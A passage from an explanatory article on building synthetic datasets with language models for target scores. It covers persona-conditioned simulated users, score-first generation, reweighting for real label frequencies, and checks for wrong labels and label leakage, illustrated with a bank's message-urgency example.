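The gap between tech-savvy and error-prone users is fairly steady for the first three levels and then jumps. From simple to vague queries, success falls by 17.3 points for the tech-savvy user and 24.7 for the error-prone user, although the text reports a drop of 15–18 points for all personas. If the effects of vagueness and error-proneness were additive, error-prone users with vague queries would succeed 43.9% of the time, but they succeed only 36.5% of the time. A developer who tested the two separately and added the drops would therefore overestimate the success rate for error-prone customers with vague queries.

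Some of that jump could be chance, and the table doesn't give the sample sizes needed to check. If the 49,331 conversations were spread evenly over the eight profiles and four levels, the increase in the gap from 10.9 to 18.3 points would be about three standard errors, again without allowing for shared scenarios. The two controls are independent because the program draws them separately, whether or not their effects on the agent are additive.

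Khedar and colleagues write that the spread between personas "is not an artifact of the generator", because competent, cooperative users really are easier to serve. But they acknowledge that separating real difficulty from quirks of the simulated user would require people to rate the user's messages, which they had not done. According to the StateGen paper, nobody had compared the judge's scores with human scores either.

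The prompt told the generator to make some users difficult. If a prompt asks for a user who makes mistakes and forbids the words that would identify the problem, and the agent then struggles, the result shows that the simulated user followed its instructions and that the agent is sensitive to them. A bank could reasonably use such users as a stress test, but the outcome would look much the same if real error-prone customers behaved quite differently, or if the true gap were 3 points or 30. The instructions may even affect the scoring directly. Khedar and colleagues attributed a 0.8-point fall in the agent's communication score in disputes to the user being harder to satisfy, not to the agent communicating worse.

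There are also signs that the messages don't match real traffic. Khedar and colleagues say the vague level does, and give "help pls" as an example of how real customers write. But that is two words, and all four of their levels require an opening of at least three. In a different setting, *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compared persona-conditioned queries for an online shop's search box with a month of real ones. Of the real queries, 47.3% had two words or fewer, against 0.9% of the synthetic ones. People write more to a support desk than to a search box, so the bank's share of such short openings would be lower, but PayPal's simulated users could not produce any if they kept to the word limits.

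Better evidence would have to come from real customers, and other researchers have compared simulated users with real ones in general. For PayPal's profiles, one could find customers who keep correcting themselves in real support conversations and check whether the agent fails them more often, by a margin similar to the simulated one, in the same scenarios. Khedar and colleagues say their gaps are faithful to what they observe in production, but they give no production figures.

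## Why are samples generated for a target score, and how?

Setting the number of samples per scenario still leaves the mix of scores to chance. If one message in fifty is an emergency (a score of 5), 200 messages about disputed charges would include only about four emergencies.

### Writing first or labelling first

One remedy is to keep generating and scoring messages, without a target score, until there are enough 5s. *PersonaHate* (2026), a pipeline for synthetic hate speech, has a model write posts from personas, then has six judge models label them. The majority view of human raters matched 87% of those labels. These labels describe the finished text, but the method is wasteful for rare scores. The bank would have to generate and score about 10,000 messages to get 200 that deserve a 5.

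The alternative is to choose the score first and then ask for a message that fits it. If the chosen score is 5, 200 requests produce 200 messages labelled 5.

Generating samples for a target score avoids paying people to label them. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that people would need about 1,000 minutes and $221–300 to label 3,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative. GPT-3 could generate 3,000 labelled sentences in 46 minutes for $14.37. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 generated samples reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on human-curated data.

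A model that learns to give scores also needs examples of every score. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, found that an existing set of 67,500 graded answers had so many with the top score of 5 that balancing the scores left only 30,000 answers. A judge trained on the unbalanced set could do well by answering 5 nearly every time.

Language models can also be better at writing text to fit a label than at predicting the label of existing text. When Li, Bonatti and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to name the emotion in tweets, it scored 0.30 on F1, a measure of classification that runs from 0 to 1. A much smaller model scored 0.40 after training on tweets that GPT-3.5 had written to fit a given emotion. The smaller model also did better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but on the other four tasks GPT-3.5 did better by answering directly.

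Some developers cover the range of scores by using models of different ability, without requesting particular scores. *RecurSE* (2026) takes answers from weak, middling and strong models in the ratio 1:2:1. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) trains judges on answers from 15 models in equal shares. For *RealMath-Eval* (2026), models of varying ability wrote 224 synthetic student answers, which human experts then graded, and 30% earned at most a fifth of the marks. The mistakes in these answers are natural because no model was imitating someone bad at mathematics. But the method works only when the score measures quality. A weaker model writes worse messages to a bank but not more urgent ones, so a developer who wants messages at different levels of urgency has to request them.

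### One customer at three scores

Take Derek, the retired bus driver, and keep the disputed charge. Suppose that a 3 means a member of staff should deal with the message within a few days. Three invented messages could all begin "Hello, I was looking at my account on the tablet and there's £240 gone to a shop I've never heard of", and continue like this:

| Target score | Rest of the message | What earns the score |
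|---|---|---|
| 1 | I pressed the dispute button and it went through, and it gave me a number to keep. How long does it take before the money comes back? I've written the number on the calendar. Derek | The dispute is open, and the agent can answer the question |
| 3 | I pressed the dispute button and a week later it says closed, no reason given. I've got a letter from the shop saying they never had my order. Who do I send it to? Derek | Somebody must read the letter, but a short wait does no harm |
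| 5 | Two more have come up since I started typing this, £180 and £95. I pressed the button to freeze the card and it says try again later. The card is here in my hand. Derek | Money is leaving the account, and Derek can't stop it |

The three messages have the same length, voice and topic, and none contains a word like "urgent", so an agent that scores all of them correctly must have used the facts. *CAUSE* (2024) applies the same idea to existing customer-service dialogues. A model writes alternative turns that should change how satisfied the customer is, to test whether satisfaction estimators detect the change.

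Across a whole dataset, the developer can't show every persona at every score, but can draw the two independently. Scenarios do limit the scores, since a question about opening hours can hardly deserve a 5, so the rule applies within each scenario:

$$q(p, s, y) = q(p, s)\, q(y \mid s)$$

Here $q(y \mid s)$ is the mix of scores that the developer chose for scenario $s$, and it does not depend on the persona $p$. Suppose instead that scores depend on the persona. Half the personas are retired and half are students, and the data has equal numbers of 1s and 5s. If retired personas get 80% of the 5s and students get 80% of the 1s, an agent can predict 80% of the scores correctly by working out the writer's age and ignoring the problem. A test set made the same way would not expose this. When scores are drawn independently of the persona, predicting from age is right only 50% of the time.

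In *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items*, Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) needed essays by people whose exact level of depression they knew, to check a new way of measuring it. They drew 3,000 depression levels from a bell curve, one for each synthetic student, and gave each student a random age, gender, subject, hobby and US state. GPT-4o-mini received this profile, with the depression level described in words, and wrote an essay and twelve sentence completions. The prompt banned direct mentions of depression and included five randomly chosen real students' answers to each task to set the tone.

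*QuAD* (2026) draws the scores first, and a model then generates a persona whose education and career fit them. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), a model uses a person's questionnaire answers to write a biography, filling in fields such as gender, race and sexual orientation. Both methods produce coherent characters, but any stereotype the model has learned about who scores high becomes a pattern in the data.

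A small set of hand-written personas can cause the same problem. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested chatbots with ten simulated users, each with one of four suicide-risk levels. With so few users per level, if a chatbot does worse at the highest level, the cause may be the risk level or something else about those two or three users. Creating a version of every user at every risk level would separate the two effects, but it would require 40 profiles instead of ten.

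If older customers do send more urgent messages, a dataset that samples age and urgency independently won't contain that pattern. A bank that knows the true frequencies can restore the pattern afterwards by weighting the samples. If the generator has already introduced its own correlation between age and urgency, the bank must first find out what that correlation is.

### Two early datasets

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had a language model write statements that a given persona would or would not endorse. They filtered the statements and had people check the labels. A persona is an outlook that the model under test may share. To invent an example, a cautious persona would endorse "I'd rather keep my savings in cash". Each statement's label is its target score, either "agree" or "disagree".

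The set contains 500 statements of each kind per persona, so a model that agrees with everything matches the persona exactly half the time. This lets the developer tell a general tendency to agree from a real leaning. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) sampled 100 statements for each of 22 personas and counted how often changing a model's bargaining behaviour also flipped its opinions. Models often refused to answer, and the researchers dropped every statement that any version refused, which can leave unequal numbers of the two kinds.

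Prometheus extended the idea from two labels to five. Kim and colleagues wanted an open judge model that could grade any answer against any rubric, where a rubric is a criterion with a description of each score from 1 to 5. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric. For each instruction, it wrote a reference answer deserving a 5 and a separate response for each target score from 1 to 5. This gave 100,000 responses, 20,000 per score.

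GPT-4 received the rubric, the reference answer and an instruction to write "a response that would get a score of" the chosen number. It also had to write feedback justifying that score, which was fixed before the response was written. The feedback had to end with "So the overall score is" and the number.

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, and if the responses written for a score of 5 were also the longest, the trained judge would learn to give longer responses higher scores. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues counted the sentences in each reference answer and told GPT-4 to write the same number at every score. Most responses were about 200 tokens (word pieces) long, whatever their score. The prompt also forbade the rubric's own keywords, so a response for a rubric on politeness couldn't include a statement that it was polite. In early trials, asking for all the parts in one request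 had failed because the responses at different scores were too similar.

The grades given by Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model, correlated with human grades at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. That comparison used only 45 items, so the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94 and the difference could easily be chance. On a test set that GPT-4 had written to match target scores, Prometheus's grades correlated with those scores at 0.86 and GPT-4's own grades at only 0.74. Kim and colleagues point out that Prometheus had trained on the same kind of data. It had probably learned what GPT-4 writes when asked for a response that scores 2, which only partly overlaps with what deserves a 2.

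*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier could partly predict a judge's scores from the rubric alone, without seeing the response. Some of this may be legitimate, since certain criteria are harder to meet. But a judge can't learn to associate a rubric with particular scores from Prometheus's training data, because every instruction and rubric appears equally often with every score. Drawing personas and scores independently gives the same protection.

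### Telling the generator what a 3 is

A score alone gives a generator little information, so pipelines define what the score means. Prometheus uses a rubric. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 first write a standard description of each step from −5 to 5 on the dominance and warmth scales, then write sentences to fit those descriptions. They report 1,210 sentences labeled on both scales, which would be ten for each of the 121 combinations of scores.

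Real examples can replace the description of the target level. *A Novel Data Augmentation Approach for Automatic Speaking Assessment on Opinion Expressions* (2025) gives the generator several real test answers from the desired level and has it continue in their style. This bases the level on human examiners' grades, but it needs graded answers at every level, and developers usually turn to synthetic data because the rare levels have few or none.

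*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, adds a check to the request. It tracks which scores it has filled for each source text, requests a sample for a missing score, and has a second model grade the result. If the grade misses the target, the program tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. If 2s take more attempts than 5s, they will on average come from higher temperatures, and a judge could learn to recognise their odder wording.

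The most detailed recent recipe belongs to Chiron, a model that estimates psychological traits from a person's writing. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, needed texts covering the full range of 109 traits, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write 25,000 candidates. Each request gives the trait's definition and then sets these controls separately:

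- **Direction:** the text shows the trait or its opposite. An opposing text needs positive evidence, so one about an impatient person must show impatience and can't merely leave patience out.
- **Strength:** weak means exactly one mild clue, medium means clear but limited evidence, and strong means decisive or repeated evidence.
- **Setting and form:** there are ten everyday contexts, such as work or conflict, and the text is an episode, an opinion or a self-reflection.
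- **Length:** the range is 8–99, 100–250 or 250–500 words. Longer texts may add neutral detail but no further evidence, so "a long weak item must remain weak".

The prompt bans trait names and scores from the text. It also bans mirrored pairs like Derek's three messages, because training data benefits from variety, and 25,000 texts built from shared templates would have little of it. Such matched sets are better suited to testing whether a model uses the right evidence.

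Ye and colleagues don't use the requested strength as the label. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each text with 20 others for the same trait and chose which author had more of it. Each text appeared ten times in first position and ten times in second, to cancel any preference for position. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the 500,000 choices into scores between −1 and 1. This model gives each text $i$ a score $\theta_i$ such that, in its usual form,

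$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)/\tau}}$$

Ye and colleagues set $\tau = 0.15$, so a text that scores 0.3 above another should win 88% of comparisons between the two. They then selected texts by how certain each score was, how well it agreed with the comparisons, and how stable it was when refitted on separate halves or other subsets of the comparisons. They also checked that each score was in the requested direction. After removing irrelevant texts, explicit labels and duplicates, they sampled evenly across the range of scores and kept 15,250 texts, or 61%.

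Chiron's pipeline thus sets a target before generating each text and scores the text afterwards. Requesting extreme texts ensures that the pool contains them, and comparing the texts determines where each one falls on the scale. The scores average zero for every trait by construction, so they only rank texts relative to the rest of the generated pool. A bank would still need someone to decide which score means "a member of staff should read this today". It is also hard to tell how much this method helped. Chiron's estimates correlate at 0.39 with people's self-reports, against 0.32–0.35 for leading general models, but these texts make up less than a third of the data that trained it to measure traits.

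### Correcting for the real frequencies

Generating the same number of samples for every score gives the dataset a mix of scores that no real inbox has. Suppose the bank reduces urgency to two classes, "needs a human now" and "doesn't", and tests its agent on 500 synthetic messages of each. The agent catches 90% of the urgent messages (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the rest (its specificity). It raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90%.

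If 5% of messages in real traffic are urgent, then out of 1,000 messages the agent catches 45 of the 50 urgent ones and raises false alarms on 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are right, a precision of 32%. The agent is no worse than before, but ordinary messages now far outnumber urgent ones, so a larger share of its alarms are false. Accuracy doesn't show the change, because it is 90% in both cases.

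The same shift affects each prediction of a model trained on balanced data. Write $q(y)$ for the share of score $y$ in the synthetic data and $\pi(y)$ for its share in real traffic. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a score given a text is proportional to how likely the text is at that score, times how common the score is:

$$P_{\text{syn}}(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\, q(y), \qquad P_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\, \pi(y)$$

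If $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in both, dividing one by the other removes it, which leaves

$$P_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{syn}}(y \mid x)\, \pi(y)/q(y)}{\sum_{y'} P_{\text{syn}}(y' \mid x)\, \pi(y')/q(y')}$$

So the developer multiplies each label's predicted probability by the label's real frequency divided by its synthetic frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the balanced model gives a message a 0.9 probability of being urgent, the results are 0.9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.09 for "urgent" and 0.1 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.19 for "not urgent". The corrected probability is 0.09/0.28, or 32% again. A message in real traffic has an even chance of being urgent when the balanced model's predicted probability is 0.95.

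With five scores the calculation is the same. The table uses invented real frequencies and an invented prediction for the message in which Derek's bill is due tomorrow:

| Score | Model's prediction | Synthetic share | Real share | Product | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.113 | 27% |
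| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.200 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 7% |

The most likely score is still 4, but the chance of a 5 falls from 30% to 7%. The agent should still consider that smaller chance, because the decision to hand over depends on the costs as well as the corrected probability. If passing a message to staff costs £4 and missing an emergency costs £500, handing over is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 0.8%.

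Leaving out the correction can make scoring much worse. In *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, Bexte and Zesch (2025) had a language model answer 84 school science questions, writing 100 answers per question for each of five labels, from "correct" to "off-topic". They then gave each real pupil's answer the label of the most similar synthetic one. When the synthetic labels had the same proportions as the real ones, this method scored 0.30 on F1 averaged over the labels. With equal numbers per label, it fell on average below 0.21, the score from always guessing the most common label. Many of the synthetic answers also didn't fit their labels, which kept both figures low. This method outputs no probabilities to correct, so a developer would have to match the proportions in the data instead.

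Either way, the developer needs to know the real frequencies, which aren't available until the product has users. The result depends heavily on them. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, for example, precision is 16% if 2% of messages are urgent and 50% if 10% are. It makes sense to report the whole range until real traffic narrows it. If the mix of scores differs by scenario, each scenario needs its own $\pi$ and $q$.

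Removing $P(x \mid y)$ from the correction also assumes that synthetic and real messages with the same score have the same distribution, including the proportions that are vague, blunt or borderline. As with scenarios, reweighting can't fix a mismatch in that distribution. If real emergencies are harder to spot than synthetic ones, so that the agent catches 60% of them instead of 90%, its precision when 5% of messages are emergencies is 24%, but the formula still gives 32%.

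Two studies give reason to expect such a difference. Pielage and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1's sentences displayed their traits clearly, whereas real conversations are full of replies like "Okay" that reveal almost nothing. Watson and colleagues ran the same method on real and synthetic students. The real students' texts added as much information about depression as 6.3 questionnaire items, while the synthetic students' texts added as much as 16.

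## Does the generated text deserve the score it was given?

The score in a prompt is only an instruction, and the generator can mishandle it in several ways. If the bank asks for a message with an urgency of 2, the generator may write one that most readers would rate 4, so the stored label is wrong. It may write a message that deserves a 2 but is much easier to score than real ones. Or it may put a phrase like "no rush at all" into every 2, so an agent can find the score without understanding the customer's problem. This is called label leakage. A dataset can pass a test for one of these failures and still have the others.

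### Text that misses the requested score

The clearest example comes from English teaching. In *DREsS*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2024) released 2,279 essays by students at a South Korean college. The students' teachers had graded each essay for content, organization and language, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Teachers rarely give low grades, so the team looked for ways to produce synthetic essays at every score. In one, they gave GPT-4o the persona of a student on the course, an explanation of the grading criteria and five real essays from different score ranges, then asked for an essay with a particular score and with mistakes and typos to match.

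A scoring model then graded 900 of these essays, 100 for each requested score. Yoo and colleagues compared its grades with the requested scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of scores:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays with requested score $i$ and grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if requests and grades were unrelated. Because the difference between request and grade is squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated scores give 0 on average.

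GPT-4o's essays reached 0.298 for content, 0.219 for organization and 0.158 for language. Their average grades were 4.21, 4.13 and 4.30, although the requested scores averaged 3. One essay meant to earn a 1 describes a planned trip to Japan. It has a clear opening, examples in each main paragraph and no grammatical mistakes.

These low figures don't mean that GPT-4o ignored the score. Expanding the squares gives kappa in terms of means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and the covariance of requests $x$ and grades $y$:

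$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

The requested scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.29. The language grades have a mean of 4.30 and a reported spread of 0.30, so the denominator of kappa is 1.67 + 0.09 + 1.69 = 3.45. A kappa of 0.158 then implies a covariance of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.70. Requests for higher scores produced better language, but each extra point requested raised the grade by only about 0.16. A request for a 1 would earn about 4.0 on average, and a request for a 5 about 4.6. The labels are therefore roughly right at the top of the scale but about three points too low at the bottom.

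The comparison is less certain because the scoring model was trained partly on the team's other kind of synthetic essay. To make an essay with score $x$, that method takes a real essay graded 4.5 or 5 and spoils a share $(5-x)/5$ of its sentences. For a score of 2, it spoils 12 sentences out of 20. Depending on the criterion, it swaps their order, replaces them with sentences from essays on other topics or inserts ungrammatical ones. These essays matched their requested scores with an average kappa of 0.661, but the scoring model's training on similar essays may have raised that figure. The same training may also have led the model to associate low grades with spoiled sentences and so overrate tidy but weak essays. Results on real essays are better evidence for the method. Adding the spoiled essays to the training data raised one model's agreement with teachers from 0.551 to 0.685.

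Newer models have the same difficulty. In *StudentSim* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 on a measure of how faithfully it simulated chess students, and GPT-4o scored 0.22. Prompted models either solved problems beyond the student's level or missed problems that the student would have solved. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for a model's tendency to set its own ability level. The simulated learners then differ little from one another and rarely make the errors that real learners make. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) points out that training models to be helpful and accurate conflicts with having them play a novice. The weakest work is the hardest to simulate. The synthetic computer science assignments in *SCALEFeedback* (2025) roughly matched the marks of typical submissions but not those of very poor ones.

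The bank's problem may be milder, because a model doesn't have to hide its knowledge to write an urgent message. But labels can also fail when the request is for good work. Bexte and Zesch's synthetic answers to school science questions had five requested labels, from "correct" to "off-topic". They took 250 answers to each of three questions, shuffled them and hid the labels, and three annotators relabelled them. The annotators' agreed labels matched the requested ones for 392 of the 750 answers, or 52%. The rate for a single label and question ranged from 24% to 94%, and only 57 of the 150 answers requested as "correct" were judged correct. On a question about how a longer string changes the pitch of a sound, 14 of the 50 answers requested as "correct" contradicted the right answer.

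The generator was a fairly small model, a compressed DeepSeek-V2, and each prompt asked for ten answers at once, so a stronger model might do better. The cost of wrong labels is clear, though. Bexte and Zesch trained a sentence-similarity model on different versions of the data and tested it on real pupils' answers to the same three questions:

| Training data per question | Average F1 on real answers |
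|---|---|
| About 40 real answers | 0.50 |
| 250 synthetic answers, requested labels | 0.06 |
| 250 synthetic answers, annotators' labels | 0.58 |

The last two rows use the same synthetic texts. Relabelling also changed the label proportions, which could explain part of the gain, but the annotators' labels still did better when Bexte and Zesch sampled an equal number of texts per label from both versions. The synthetic answers were therefore useful only after people had graded them, which the requested labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

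### Training a generator to make mistakes

If prompting doesn't produce realistic mistakes, a developer can train the generator on them. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on learners' essays in which tags mark each mistake, its type and its correction. The model learned to write such tagged essays from a topic and a target level, and a script then removed the tags but left the mistakes. For comparison, Nguyen also trained the same model on the same essays without tags.

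Nguyen then trained essay scorers on real essays and on both kinds of synthetic essay, and tested all of them on real essays that neither the scorers nor the generators had seen. These are the results with the largest training sets:

| Essay collection and measure | Real essays | Synthetic, no tags | Synthetic, tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge exam: average error, 0–20 scale | 1.84 | 1.97 | 1.81 |
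| Cambridge exam: weighted kappa | 0.585 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Write & Improve: correct level | 72.7% | 58.8% | 69.8% |
| Write & Improve: weighted kappa | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.821 |
| ELLIPSE: average error, 1–5 scale | 0.361 | 0.439 | 0.433 |
| ELLIPSE: weighted kappa | 0.701 | 0.596 | 0.612 |

On the Cambridge exam, training on tagged synthetic essays matched training on real ones in average error but not in kappa. On Write & Improve, an online writing service, it came close on both measures. It helped little on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners in which software rather than people had marked the mistakes. With only 50 or 100 training essays, the tags did not help consistently. With 200, they helped on ELLIPSE and mostly on the Cambridge exam, but not on Write & Improve.

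These small tests also don't show what a developer with only 50 real essays could achieve, because each generator had trained on the full set of real training essays, about 1,700 for the Cambridge exam. Somebody with that many graded essays could train a scorer on them directly. The generated essays still had fewer mistakes per 100 words than real ones, and the gap tended to narrow at higher levels, so the weakest writers were again the hardest to imitate.

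### Text that makes the score too obvious

Correct labels can also mislead, if the texts are too easy to tell apart. As a simple model, suppose a number $x$ sums up the evidence of urgency in a message. Among urgent messages, it follows a bell curve around $d/2$ with a standard deviation of 1, and among the rest, the same curve around $-d/2$. With equal numbers of both, the best rule is to call a message urgent when $x$ is above 0, which gives

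$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/2), \qquad \log\frac{P(\text{urgent} \mid x)}{P(\text{not urgent} \mid x)} = d\,x$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is 1.5 for real messages and 4 for synthetic ones, the same rule is right 77% of the time on real messages and 98% on synthetic ones. Training on the synthetic messages also makes the agent overconfident. For a message with $x = 0.5$, it would report an 88% chance of urgency when the right figure is 68%. The correction for real frequencies wouldn't fix this.

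Because GPT-4.1's sentences on dominance and warmth were so clear-cut, Pielage and colleagues used them only for training. For testing, they collected 109 short and long messages that were more realistic, from both patients and doctors. Three experts with a background in psychology rated each message, and the median rating became the target score.

Two versions of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, were trained on the synthetic sentences. On the eleven-point scale from −5 to 5, the better version matched the experts' dominance score exactly for 26% of messages and was within one point for 62%. For warmth, the figures were 16% and 42%. Without the training, the same model matched the experts' score exactly at most 2% of the time on dominance and 4% on warmth, so training improved the model even though the synthetic sentences were clear-cut.

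Pielage and colleagues don't report accuracy on synthetic sentences held back from training, so we can't tell how much accuracy fell between synthetic and realistic messages. The low scores may also have other causes. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement). Much larger models, which had not trained on the synthetic sentences, did little better, with at most 30% exact matches on dominance and 32% on warmth. To isolate the effect, one would train one copy of the same model on clear-cut sentences and another on an equal number of borderline sentences, then test both on the realistic messages.

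### Wording that gives the score away

Label leakage is easiest to see when there are only two labels. Li and colleagues tested six text classification tasks and found it in one, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. GPT-3.5 wrote a passage and then a question that had to have a given answer, such as "false". One result was "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?" The word "only" suggests that the answer is no, so a model can learn to look for such words and ignore the passage. Li and colleagues also listed "not", "significant", "just", "few" and "little".

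To remove the hints, Li and colleagues had the model rephrase each question as if somebody were typing it into a search engine, without showing it the answer. They then trained a classifier on each version, with 1,000 synthetic examples, and tested it on real questions:

| Generation prompt contained | Questions with a telltale word | After rephrasing | F1 | After rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
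| A topic, no examples | 230 | 208 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| One real example | 131 | 74 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Three real examples | 90 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Five real examples | 57 | 28 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The gains in the first two rows are large, and 0.77 equals the score from 1,000 real examples, but removing telltale words doesn't explain these gains well. In the first row, F1 quadrupled although 208 of the 230 questions with such words remained. In the last two rows, rephrasing removed at least half of these questions and F1 fell slightly. The instruction to write like a search query also made the questions more like the real ones in BoolQ, which could have helped whether or not the telltale words were removed. This experiment doesn't separate the two effects, though rephrasing without the label is easy and worth trying. Adding 100 real examples to the unrephrased data worked almost as well, with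 F1 between 0.70 and 0.76.

Finding leakage doesn't prove that a model relies on it. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026), 79–91% of the synthetic patents mentioned the name of a label, compared with 50% of real patents. But the classifier didn't improve most on the labels with the most excess mentions, and most of the improvement remained after the researchers masked the names.

### Checks on a finished dataset

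The most direct check is blind relabelling, as Bexte and Zesch did it, in which several people score the shuffled messages without seeing the requested scores. The bank should look at the match rate for each requested score, because an overall rate can hide a score that nearly always fails. With 50 messages per score, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Mixing in some real messages, if there are any, would also show how far the raters agree on those. Bexte and Zesch's annotators agreed less on synthetic answers (pairwise kappas of 0.31–0.59) than on real ones (0.45–0.91), so some mismatches may come from answers with no clear label.

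A model can do the relabelling more cheaply. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) had a language model rate how well each of 10,000 synthetic course reviews supported its labels, and used the ratings to filter the data. The model's judgements agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.56, which is useful but far from perfect. A judge from the same model family as the generator may also misread text in the same ways.

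Blind relabelling doesn't detect leakage or excessive clarity, and both make a dataset look better. If every text with a score of 5 begins with "URGENT", the raters will agree with every label.

A shallow classifier is better at finding such hints. The developer trains a simple model, such as logistic regression, on each message's length and word counts, then tests it on other synthetic messages. With five equally common scores, guessing is right 20% of the time, so 70% accuracy would be suspicious. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tests whether a classifier with six surface features can tell right answers from wrong ones in published benchmarks. It reports AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which tests whether models recognise made-up answers, but only 0.525 on the real BoolQ questions.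 Checking length alone can miss some hints, since on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, word count gave an AUC of 0.710 and all six features gave 0.821.

The classifier can also score high without any leakage, because some words legitimately indicate urgency. Real customers who can't freeze a stolen card will write "freeze" and "stolen" too. If the developer has real messages with scores, they can run the classifier on them to see whether the same words still predict the score. A low classifier score doesn't rule out leakage, since the hint may be in the plot. If every message scored 4 involves a bill due tomorrow, but describes it in different words, counting words may not reveal the pattern.

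The next check is to predict the score from the persona alone. If the developer drew personas and scores independently within each scenario, this should do no better than guessing from the scenario. With equally common scores, that is 20% accuracy, give or take 3.5 points on 500 test messages. The check is useful even if the draws were independent, because filtering can break the independence. For example, if the filter rejects calm messages from anxious personas, the remaining messages from those personas will have higher scores.

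Checking whether the persona predicts the requested score does not detect bias in the writing itself. Suppose the generator makes retired customers sound more desperate, so that their text reads like a 4 when the requested score was 3. The requested scores are still balanced across personas, so the persona does not predict them. The developer can detect this bias only by repeating the check with the scores from blind relabelling.

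The last check, and the closest to what the bank wants to know, is to train a model on the synthetic data and test it on real messages. The result needs to be compared with always guessing the most common score and with training on whatever real data is available. For the course reviews, a model trained only on synthetic data achieved about 52% of the performance of one trained on real reviews. Training on synthetic reviews and then real ones matched or slightly exceeded training on real ones alone.

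A poor result doesn't show which failure caused it. Problems with rare scores may also go unnoticed when the result is good, because a real test set contains few examples of them. Results also depend on the measure used. Nguyen's synthetic exam essays matched real ones in average error but did worse in kappa.

### Choosing the label afterwards

All of these problems are less serious if the requested score never becomes the label. The developer can write the situation first and decide the answer in a separate step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, did this for survey questions, where the label is a particular person's answer. They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, and made synthetic training data for a model that predicts how people respond. Their procedure has these steps:

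1. Choose a participant and a type of question, such as whether he would buy a household product at a given price. The generator sees the participant's persona and some of his real answers.
2. Have the generator write a new question with options. Code rejects questions that are too close to the test questions. The generator also writes an answer at this point, but the pipeline discards it.
3. Have the generator answer the question six times as the participant. The prompt now includes how often real participants chose each answer under the same condition, for example how many bought a product at that multiple of its usual price.
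4. Keep the most common answer as the label if it has at least 60% of the votes, meaning four of six.

The real frequencies in step 3 are the "anchor", which is supposed to stop the generator from relying on its own estimate of what people usually do.

Data made this way by a generator trained on prediction-market prices raised a small model's accuracy on 100 unseen people from 44.5% to 60.0%. The same procedure reached only 46.8% with the original generator, which lacked that training. Most of the gain therefore depends on the generator's training, and anchoring and voting alone don't explain it. Zhao and colleagues report no version without the anchor, so the anchor's own contribution is unknown.

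The vote can also undo the anchor. Suppose 70% of people buy at some price, and the generator, with little in the persona to go on, answers "buy" with a probability of 0.7 each time. At least four of six answers are "buy" in 74% of cases and "don't buy" in 7%. The remaining 19% are ties, which the pipeline drops. Of the labels it keeps, 91% are "buy". The labels keep the real frequencies only if the persona determines the answer, so that the generator answers consistently for each person but differently across people. This is easy to check by comparing the final labels with the real frequencies.

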